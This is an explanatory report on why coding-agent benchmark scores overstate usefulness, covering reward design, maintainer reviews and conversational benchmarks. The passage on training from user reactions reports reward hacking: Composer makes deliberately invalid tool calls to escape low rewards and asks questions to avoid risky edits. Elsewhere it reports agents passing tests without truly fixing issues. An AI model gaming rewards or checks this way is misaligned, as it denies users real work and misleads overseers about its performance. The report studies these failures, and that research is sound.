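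Training tasks need fair tests, because unfair ones may make cheating more likely. If a task's hidden tests check for a detail the task never stated, training rewards the model for guessing what the test writer wanted. The Qwen Team used an AI judge to check its training tasks for unclear requests and mismatched tests. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved. Removing the faulty tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

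### When every attempt passes

Even a perfectly fair reward can run out of things to teach. In GRPO, a common training method that compares attempts at the same task, the strength of the push for or against attempt *i* is its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the top of the fraction is zero and the group provides no training signal. (The bottom is zero too, so training software adds a tiny number to it.) If attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, the chance that all eight get the same result is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

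| Pass rate on a task | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A training reward saturates when a model passes a task so often that much of the computing time spent training on it is wasted. At a 95% pass rate, two-thirds of that time is wasted, even though the model still fails one attempt in twenty.

Adding a small reward for something else, such as tidy code, creates differences between the attempts again, but dividing by the standard deviation then exaggerates them. Suppose all eight attempts pass, four with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.99 because of a slightly untidy comment. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. These are the same advantages as in a group where four attempts pass and four fail, so a trivial difference in style affects training as much as the difference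 between working and broken code. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason. Without it, the advantages would be ±0.005 when all eight attempts pass and ±0.5 when four fail.

The usual remedy is to train on harder tasks. Later in Composer 2's training, Cursor chose more of the tasks on which the model needed many turns and a lot of thinking. Companies that do this will improve their models mostly on hard work, which would help explain why developers with mostly easy tasks notice so little. On an easy request, the old and new models may both produce working code, even if one takes five minutes instead of one and its code is messier. A test-based reward is the same for both, so more of this training gives no reason to expect neater or faster answers.

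### A higher score and a more tiresome agent

Cognition, the company behind Devin, saw the side effects in its own model. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares SWE-1.6 with its predecessor, SWE-1.5. Both started from the same pretrained model and generate text at the same speed. SWE-1.6 went through a refined and much larger round of reinforcement learning, which is therefore the likely source of the differences. Cognition also checked that none of the projects it trained on appear in SWE-Bench Pro.

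The preview scored 11% higher on that benchmark, but Cognition's staff found that it overthought, got stuck in loops, checked its own work too often and took more turns. It ran slow commands while the user waited instead of in the background, and made tool calls one at a time when several could have run at once.

It also learned to search the project with terminal commands instead of the search tools provided, because commands are more flexible and solve the task faster. This causes no problem in a benchmark run, but in the product the user may have to approve each command, and approval requests arrived every 10 to 20 seconds. A task that needs forty commands, one every fifteen seconds, would keep the user at the keyboard for ten minutes.

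Baronio and colleagues give no measurements of these habits, and the model was an unfinished preview. It also improved on SWE-1.5 in some ways, writing fewer unnecessary tests and documents and giving shorter answers. The extra thinking may also have helped raise the score on hard problems, in which case a user with a hard problem might gladly wait. But speed clearly matters to users. SWE-1.5 had done better than the company expected in users' blind comparisons of models on real tasks, and the company credits its speed.

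Cursor ran into the same habit independently. During training, Composer 2 drifted toward using only the terminal, and began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the extra rewards the company introduced in response, for coding style and communication, along with penalties for things like writing a to-do list and abandoning it. Cursor also charges the model for effort:

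*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* combines the amount of text the model produces and reads with the number of its tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for instance, the first 3 units of effort lower the reward by 2 points, and so does going from 15 to 24 units. Unnecessary steps on a quick request therefore reduce the reward sharply, but the penalty grows slowly enough that the model can keep working on a hard one. According to Cursor, the penalty taught the model to make several tool calls at once, which SWE-1.6 often failed to do.

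These side effects aren't inevitable, but someone has to notice each bad habit and design a reward that discourages it. The benchmark won't reveal these habits, because its score may be rising the whole time.

### Training on users' reactions

Users are the best judges of whether an agent helped them, and Cursor has also trained on their reactions directly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Training on real users is attractive because it avoids having to simulate them, which is much harder than simulating their computers.

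In A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, the new Composer 1.5 did slightly better. Its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't report error bars or the number of users, so the first two changes are hard to judge, but they are at least improvements in things a resolve rate doesn't measure.

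The model also found two ways to earn reward without helping:

- Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail, which spared it the low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.
- Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

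In the second case, the reward favored asking questions too much, whereas under a test-based reward an agent that asks a question fails. The case also shows a weakness in one of the reported gains, because a model that edits only when it is nearly certain will have a larger share of its edits survive, even if it leaves more of the work undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model. That is true, but the two hacks happened because the reward didn't fully capture what users want. Cursor found the hacks by monitoring other metrics, and would have more trouble finding a habit that annoys users without changing anything Cursor records.

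Most reactions are also hard to interpret. The Qwen Team had an AI judge label 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. People whose request has gone well usually move on to the next one. Of the negative messages, 56.6% concerned faulty work and 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request. Tests can catch much of the faulty work, but they help less with misunderstandings if each training task comes with a complete description.

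The team expected the coding model to exploit a reward model built from these reactions, so it trained directly on the labeled conversations instead. Scores rose on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one of them. These are again benchmark scores, although the training started from user complaints.

### Do gains on one benchmark carry over to others?

If training on benchmark-style tasks builds general skill, a model that improves on SWE-bench should also improve on other coding tasks, especially those from the same software projects. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench-style work. Three of the tests used code from Django, the project behind nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing method (a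 function belonging to a class), complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming puzzles.

All seven models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified over the models they started from. On the other tests, 18 of the 28 results got worse:

| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
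| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 |
| Writing a missing method | 6 | 1 |
| Completing a method | 1 | 6 |
| Repairing a method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

The repair results are the most surprising because SWE-bench consists largely of repairs. One model, Skywork-SWE, rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 41.8% on repairing Django methods.

The finding that training made the models worse is less certain than it first appears. Each Django test has 359 tasks, so the margin of error for a difference is about seven points by the usual formula. Only seven of the 28 changes are clearly larger. All seven are drops, but six come from two models that sometimes ignored the instructions. For the other models, the safest reading is that their performance on related tasks stayed about the same while their SWE-bench scores rose by up to 33 points.

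Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on one kind of Django task at a time. Every model improved on the task it was trained on. A small model trained on repairs went from 17.8% to 41.0% on them, while its scores on the other tasks changed by less than three points. Across all six training runs, 13 of the 18 scores on untrained tasks fell.

This evidence applies only partly to large commercial models. The paper describes the evidence for general improvement as stronger for those models, whose developers usually report gains on many benchmarks at once. The seven tested models were small. They were trained as agents, with tools and many turns, but the new tests allowed neither. Most had learned by imitating recorded attempts, without a reward. The exception, DeepSWE-Preview, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. It gained 19.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, improved slightly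 on all three Django tests and lost 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. One model's result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't suggest that training with rewards produces especially narrow gains.

It isn't clear why so little skill carried over. Shayanfar and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same label can demand quite different changes, which could be part of the reason, but they note that their analysis doesn't establish the cause.

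### Evidence of real skill

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. If a model solves a task in two of eight attempts and training raises this to eight of eight, its average score improves, but its best score out of eight stays the same. Users would still benefit, since they normally get one attempt. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, both the average and the best of several attempts improved, so the model learned to solve tasks that it had previously failed every time.

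Cursor measured this on tasks it had kept out of training, including CursorBench, a private benchmark built from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. The median request is 390 characters, at most a third of the length in public benchmarks. Improvement on brief requests for large changes is better evidence of useful skill than a higher SWE-bench score. But Cursor built the benchmark, the harness and the model, so the training may suit these tasks unusually well.

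Progress also sped up when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines on four measures of ability. On three of them, models that reason step by step before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. These models arrived with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the data can't separate their effects. All three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers.

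The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It also tests whether models can write working code, but allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training has not focused on this setup, though it has little data from before the reasoning models. If that explanation is right, progress on a kind of task depends on whether AI developers train models for it, as well as on whether a computer can check the results.

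Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons, the lengths of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. METR's latest update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while gains in other areas have been smaller. The speed of progress is more certain than the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's method, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that systematic errors in the human working times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too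 short.

The models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links this weakness to training, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm.

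Two tasks are a small sample, and judgment might be harder to learn with any training method. But developers have to use judgment all the time. It may take months of use to find out whether a new feature is worth its complexity or whether a quick fix causes trouble, and by then the training run has already assigned its rewards.

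## Would project maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

Maintainers decide what goes into a project. When they review a change, they consider, among other things, whether a quick fix will cause trouble later. They can turn down working code because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or changes things it shouldn't. Hidden tests check almost none of this. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much difference these concerns make, based on maintainers' reviews of code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

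### How METR ran the study

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The code came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

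METR uploaded each change as a pull request to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the change. The pull requests included 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before.

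The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests, and used the other 31 changes to check this. Those 31 changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers accepted a failing change for only one task. But METR didn't pick the 31 at random, and OpenAI's audit found many more tasks where good code fails the tests, so the assumption may slightly understate how much of the agents' code maintainers would accept. However, METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

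### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. On average they rated those fixes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so their objections were mostly to small things that another reviewer might have let through. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 56 of them, and writes code that maintainers would accept on 21. (These figures are invented, but close to the study's averages.)

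- Before the correction, the gap is 56 − 21 = 35 points.
- The corrected acceptance rate is 21 / 0.68 ≈ 31%.
- After the correction, the gap is 56 − 31 = 25 points.

METR's average gap was 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. In the example, 31 is 55% of 56, so about 45% of the test-passing changes would not be merged even after the correction. Without the correction, the share is over 60%.

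The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 fixes. By the usual formula, the interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap in the example would still be large, at 18 points with a baseline of 55% and 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The baseline may also be too high, because a maintainer might recognise a fix from their own project. A baseline that is too high would make the agents look worse than they are.

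The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects strict standards at the project or a strict reviewer.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The reviewers may never have checked for the speedups promised in the descriptions of these changes.

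### Why maintainers rejected working code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that doesn't match the project. More seriously, some changes fixed the issue but broke something else, and others passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.

Most of this goes beyond nitpicking. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting any test-passing change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the agents' corrected scores were still only about half their test scores.

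The reasons also changed between models, in ways the resolve rate doesn't show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the number of changes passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge barely increased, because many tasks had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, only three more changes passed, and most of the improvement was in code quality. A buyer who looked only at resolve rates would therefore have overestimated the first upgrade and underestimated the second. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code.

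METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 reports an older and much smaller comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff closely examined 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged.

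Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that, even though these four had passed the tests, a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a human. This estimate is rough and covers only four changes by a model from early 2025.

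### Are newer models closing the gap?

METR also compared how fast the two scores were rising, though it calls this part of the study weak evidence. The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. If this gap is real, benchmarks increasingly overstate progress, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the confidence interval includes zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

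The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It fitted a gentle upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line to METR's five merge rates. It then tested each fit by leaving out one coding model at a time and predicting that model's merge rate from the other four. The flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the slope (0.0129).

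These scores are much closer than they look. Their square roots show that the flat line typically missed by about 10 percentage points and the slope by about 11. This kind of test also favors a flat line, because a slope fitted to four noisy points can change a lot when one of them changes. The flat line even beat the line with a step in it, although METR describes a large rise in merge rates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. The five models also come from two companies and differ in size, so release date isn't the only difference between them. The data fit both slow improvement and none, so the post's conclusion that models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year" is far too strong.

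Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, where it publishes shorter studies, listed no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote down their criteria for merging, and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns maintainers' review comments into a second set of automatic tests, and many fixes that passed the ordinary tests failed these. Both results suggest that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers still exists, but neither shows whether it has narrowed.

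*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, more directly. Both models attempted the same 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, with a spending limit of $0.50 per task. Sonnet 4 resolved 108 and Opus 4.6 resolved 133. For the 71 tasks that both resolved, the researchers checked the patches with two programs that look for common faults and for code that is hard to maintain. Neither program found a significant difference between the models. A comparison of two DeepSeek models had the same result.

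This doesn't show that the code was equally good. One of the programs gave both Claude models the same result on 66 of the 71 tasks, so the study had almost no chance of detecting a difference. That program also rated half of the original human fixes as making the code worse, compared with 5 to 15% of the models' changes, which suggests that it doesn't measure what maintainers care about. Opus 4.6 did write shorter changes, with a median of three lines instead of six. If the finding holds, the newer model is better mostly on the tasks that only it can solve, and a developer whose tasks the old model could already solve would get much the same code as before.

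### What happens when an agent extends its own code

SWE-bench tasks end after one change, so the agent never has to work with the code it has just written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programs that they build in three to eight stages, 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent gets the new specification and its own earlier code, but no tests, no record of its earlier reasoning, and no information about later stages. One program starts as a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python has to rewrite a lot of it.

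Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. For each function they calculate

mass = C × √L

where L is its number of lines and C counts the separate paths through it, which increase with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass.

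Suppose a program has one large function with C = 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with C = 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, which grows to C = 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 30 × √144 = 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent puts the feature in new small functions instead, erosion falls.

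Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one program that Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. No agent got any of the 36 programs completely right. The table shows two series of models. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes that stage's tests and every test from earlier stages.

| | Stages solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
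|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 473 human-run Python projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's newer models wrote clearly tidier code than its older ones, but Anthropic's did not. Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but here it solved slightly fewer stages and wrote slightly wordier code. However, it took only about half as long per stage (6.8 minutes instead of 13.1), which a user would notice.

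The comparison with human projects is less fair than the comparison between models. The researchers chose some patterns because those patterns are typical of AI-written code, so we should expect agents' code to match them more often. They also report that verbosity rises about seven times as fast in agents' code, but they compare an agent's stage, which adds a whole feature, with a human commit, which may change a single line.

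Untidy code also may not slow down the next change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared how often the next request succeeded when agents had written the preceding code and when people had. In most comparisons, the success rates differed by less than three percentage points, and most of the intervals for the difference included zero. The harm may take more than one request to appear, or it may mainly affect people, who find a 240-line function much harder to read than agents do.

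### When one more message is enough

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR stresses that better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems. The extra time a user spends on code that passes the tests therefore depends on what is wrong with it.

A follow-up message is usually enough when the user can describe the fault in a sentence and see at a glance whether the agent has fixed it. Examples include missing documentation, wrong formatting and an edit to an unrelated file. Writing the message might take a minute, while METR estimated that repairs by hand take 26 minutes. If the same fault keeps coming back, the user can add a rule to the agent's standing instructions.

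Such rules can also make a model solve fewer problems, though. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average, and its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it solved only 18 of the 196 stages instead of 29. Across the models they tested, the instructions made the code tidier from the start but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse with each stage.

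The gap takes longer to close when the user has to find the fault first. If a change passes the tests but doesn't fix the problem, or breaks something the tests don't cover, the user learns this only by reading the code carefully or when something fails later. Small faults also add up, and each of the 15 pull requests that METR examined in 2025 had at least three kinds of problem. Poor structure may cause no extra work at first, then add several hours of work a month later when a new feature doesn't fit.

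Asking the agent to check its own work helps only a little with hidden faults. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) had an agent follow a set of checking procedures to review its own solutions to all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The review turned eight failures into passes and two passes into failures, and left 85 tasks unsolved. It also altered 86 of the 405 solutions that passed both before and after, so a review can change many solutions without affecting the score.

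Automatically removing unneeded edits can also break working code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 changes that passed tests, and simulated a clean-up that undoes any edit the agent's own tests don't seem to require. The clean-up removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but about one change in eight then failed the study's tests.

These differences affect what a user gains from a newer model. When Opus 4 turned failed attempts into working code with poor style, METR's merge rate hardly changed, but a user who could ask for a tidier version would have been much better off. Strict reviewers matter less to the developers in Hua's data, who mostly merged their own pull requests and could decide which faults to accept.

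## How does a working session with a person differ from a benchmark task?

A developer who dislikes part of an agent's code can ask the agent to revise it, whereas a benchmark run scores the first answer. How much this matters depends on how people work with agents, which several groups have studied by collecting real sessions.

### What people ask for

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from the code editors of JetBrains, their employer. About half of the sessions (50.9%) had only one message from the user, which matches the format of a benchmark task. But the sample contains roughly 14,000 messages, so the 33% of sessions with three or more messages must account for about 70% of the total, averaging more than six each.

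In these longer sessions, bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, for a total of 44.8%, compared with 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. People also asked the agent to explain the project's code, plan a change, review code or run a command. A language model classified the messages, and when three such models labeled the same 100 sessions, any two agreed on only about 76% of labels. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of almost 50 points. But counting messages understates the share of coding work, because "run the tests" counts as much as a request for a large feature.

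Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to three public collections of sessions and found a different mix of requests in each. In one, people mostly sent short commands to run things. In another, running things and planning dominated. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should say which users their benchmarks represent.

### Corrections and discarded code

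Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, analyzed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Only 5.9% asked for something that didn't exist yet, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 24.0% reported that something was broken, and 7.2% redirected an assistant whose code ran but wasn't what the developer wanted. A third of the messages were 50 characters or shorter, such as "Nope, still gray." These developers seem to have worked out much of what they wanted by looking at the assistant's output. Most of the projects were small and had a single contributor, so work in a large company may look different.

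*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback even if the user has only changed their mind about what to build, so the agent wasn't necessarily wrong half the time. Their classifier also disagreed with human labels on about a fifth of test messages. The Qwen Team looked for negative reactions among engineers at Alibaba and found them in only 20.0% of messages.

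The rates of pushback and interruption stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although Anthropic released several higher-scoring models in that time. If developers had kept giving the agent the same work, we would expect better models to need fewer corrections. Developers may have given the agent harder work instead, and the group of developers in the data also changed as it grew.

Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote in these sessions ended up in a commit, which is a saved change to the project. Most of the rest was code that developers decided not to keep. The share was 44.3% in the April release of the data, but the number of projects has since more than tripled and other agents have become more common, so we can't credit the rise to better models. Some discarded code is still useful, such as a script needed only once. But the data leave out sessions where the developer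 gave up and saved nothing, so the true share is probably lower.

### Where a person's minutes go

Neither study measured how long people spend reading the agent's code. A hypothetical session shows why that time matters. A developer wants to let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet but forgets to mention that unfinished drafts should stay private.

| Step | Writing (min) | Waiting (min) | Reading and testing (min) |
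|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for a download button | 3 | | |
| Agent writes the feature | | 6 | |
| Developer tries it and finds drafts in the file | | | 8 |
| Developer asks the agent to leave out drafts | 1 | | |
| Agent changes the code | | 3 | |
| Developer checks again and notices an edit to an unrelated page | | | 5 |
| Developer asks the agent to undo that edit | 1 | | |
| Agent undoes it | | 1 | |
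| Developer takes a last look and merges the change | | | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 16 |

The session takes 31 minutes, and the developer spends more than half of that time reading and testing. A benchmark version of the task would cover only the agent's first six minutes. Its request would already include the instruction to leave out drafts, so any model that can follow that instruction would pass.

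If a newer model worked twice as fast, it would save five minutes, or less if the developer does something else while waiting. If it left out the drafts without being told, it would save nine minutes by removing the second round of writing, waiting and checking. But if its higher score came from solving much harder problems, and it still included the drafts, the developer would save no time. The session could take longer if the new model used more turns than it needed, as SWE-1.6 did.

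### The same task in three messages

Slinko and colleagues tested whether sending a task in pieces makes it harder. They had a language model split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each, keeping every requirement and technical detail. Four models then attempted the original and split versions of each task three times each.

Splitting the tasks roughly doubled what the agents cost to run. The resolve rate rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varied between repeated runs. To check whether the rewriting had lost information, the researchers also sent the three pieces together in one message, but they ran this control only once, on three of the models.

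The experiment shows that two ways of working can have about the same resolve rate and very different costs. It doesn't show that conversation is harmless, because the researchers fixed all three messages in advance, regardless of what the agent did. Nobody was vague, corrected a mistake or asked for something different after seeing the result. The doubled cost is the agent's computing bill, so we can infer little from it about how much of a person's time the session would take.

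### Rebuilding real sessions as tests

To test how agents respond to feedback, evaluators need a user who reacts. Hiring developers for every run would be slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a second language model play the user. Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Meta did this in *SWE-Together* (2026), using tasks taken from real sessions.

The benchmark's tasks come from 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions, or about 1%. Automatic rules first removed sessions that had too few user messages, had no identifiable public project, or contained code written mainly by the human. A language model then rejected work that depended on things like private passwords or a live website. Finally, an agent rebuilt each remaining project as it had been at the time of the session and checked that the task could run. The remaining tasks have clear goals and visible outcomes, so the benchmark covers little of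 the open-ended work that people also do with agents.

The simulated user works from an analysis of what the original user wanted and when they stepped in. It can't just repeat the original messages, because "the dates are wrong" would make no sense if the agent got the dates right. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user reads a summary of what the agent did and decides whether to say anything. By default it stays silent, but it can ask the agent a question, redirect it, add a requirement or ask it to check something outside the project.

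A language model also judges the final code against a list of weighted goals that is the same for every agent. A run needs a score of at least 0.85 to pass. If the goals have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the code meets only the first two, it scores 0.8 and fails. The researchers separately count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent, with an explicit correction counting as 1 and a hint as 0.2.

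| | Runs passed | Corrections per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Models that passed more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. This is some of the best evidence that a more capable model saves its user effort. But the two measures overlap, because an agent that leaves work unfinished is likely to both fail and be corrected.

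The differences between neighboring models are small. Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro but only 5 points higher here, which is within the margin of error of at least nine points for 109 tasks run twice each. Opus 4.8 also needed 0.21 fewer corrections per task. If a correction takes nine minutes, as the one about drafts did in the invoice example, that saves the user about two minutes per task. GPT-5.5 passed as often as Opus 4.6 in less than half the time, a difference that pass rates don't show, although some of it may come from the servers the models ran on.

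The scoring is also imperfect. The code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining the change to the user, can't be checked from the code.

### A user who starts out vague

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 tasks with many requirements from existing benchmarks instead of using recorded sessions. A simulated user has the full task description but opens with a brief request, then inspects the agent's code and adds or corrects one requirement at a time. The researchers modeled this user on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, an expert who sends short, exacting corrections. They still used the original tests to judge whether the agent succeeded, so they could compare the same task in its original and interactive forms.

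| Tasks resolved | Full description at the start | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two best models resolved only about half as many tasks in conversation as with the full description, and cost two to four times as much to run. Their lead also shrank. Opus 4.8 was 29 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with the full description but only 8 points ahead in conversation. The size of this change is very uncertain because there were so few tasks, but a smaller lead is what we would expect if benchmarks exaggerate the differences that users notice.

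Conversation halved the best scores here, but splitting tasks had no consistent effect at JetBrains. The causes of failure suggest why. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model label the problems in failed runs. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never carried out, and another third were for ordinary programming mistakes. The JetBrains agents received three complete sets of instructions, while most agents in SWE-Interact got about seven messages, many asking for changes to code the agents had already written. The SWE-Interact agents therefore had more to keep track of and more chances to break something.

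Some of the drop isn't the agents' fault. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned.

### Knowing when to ask

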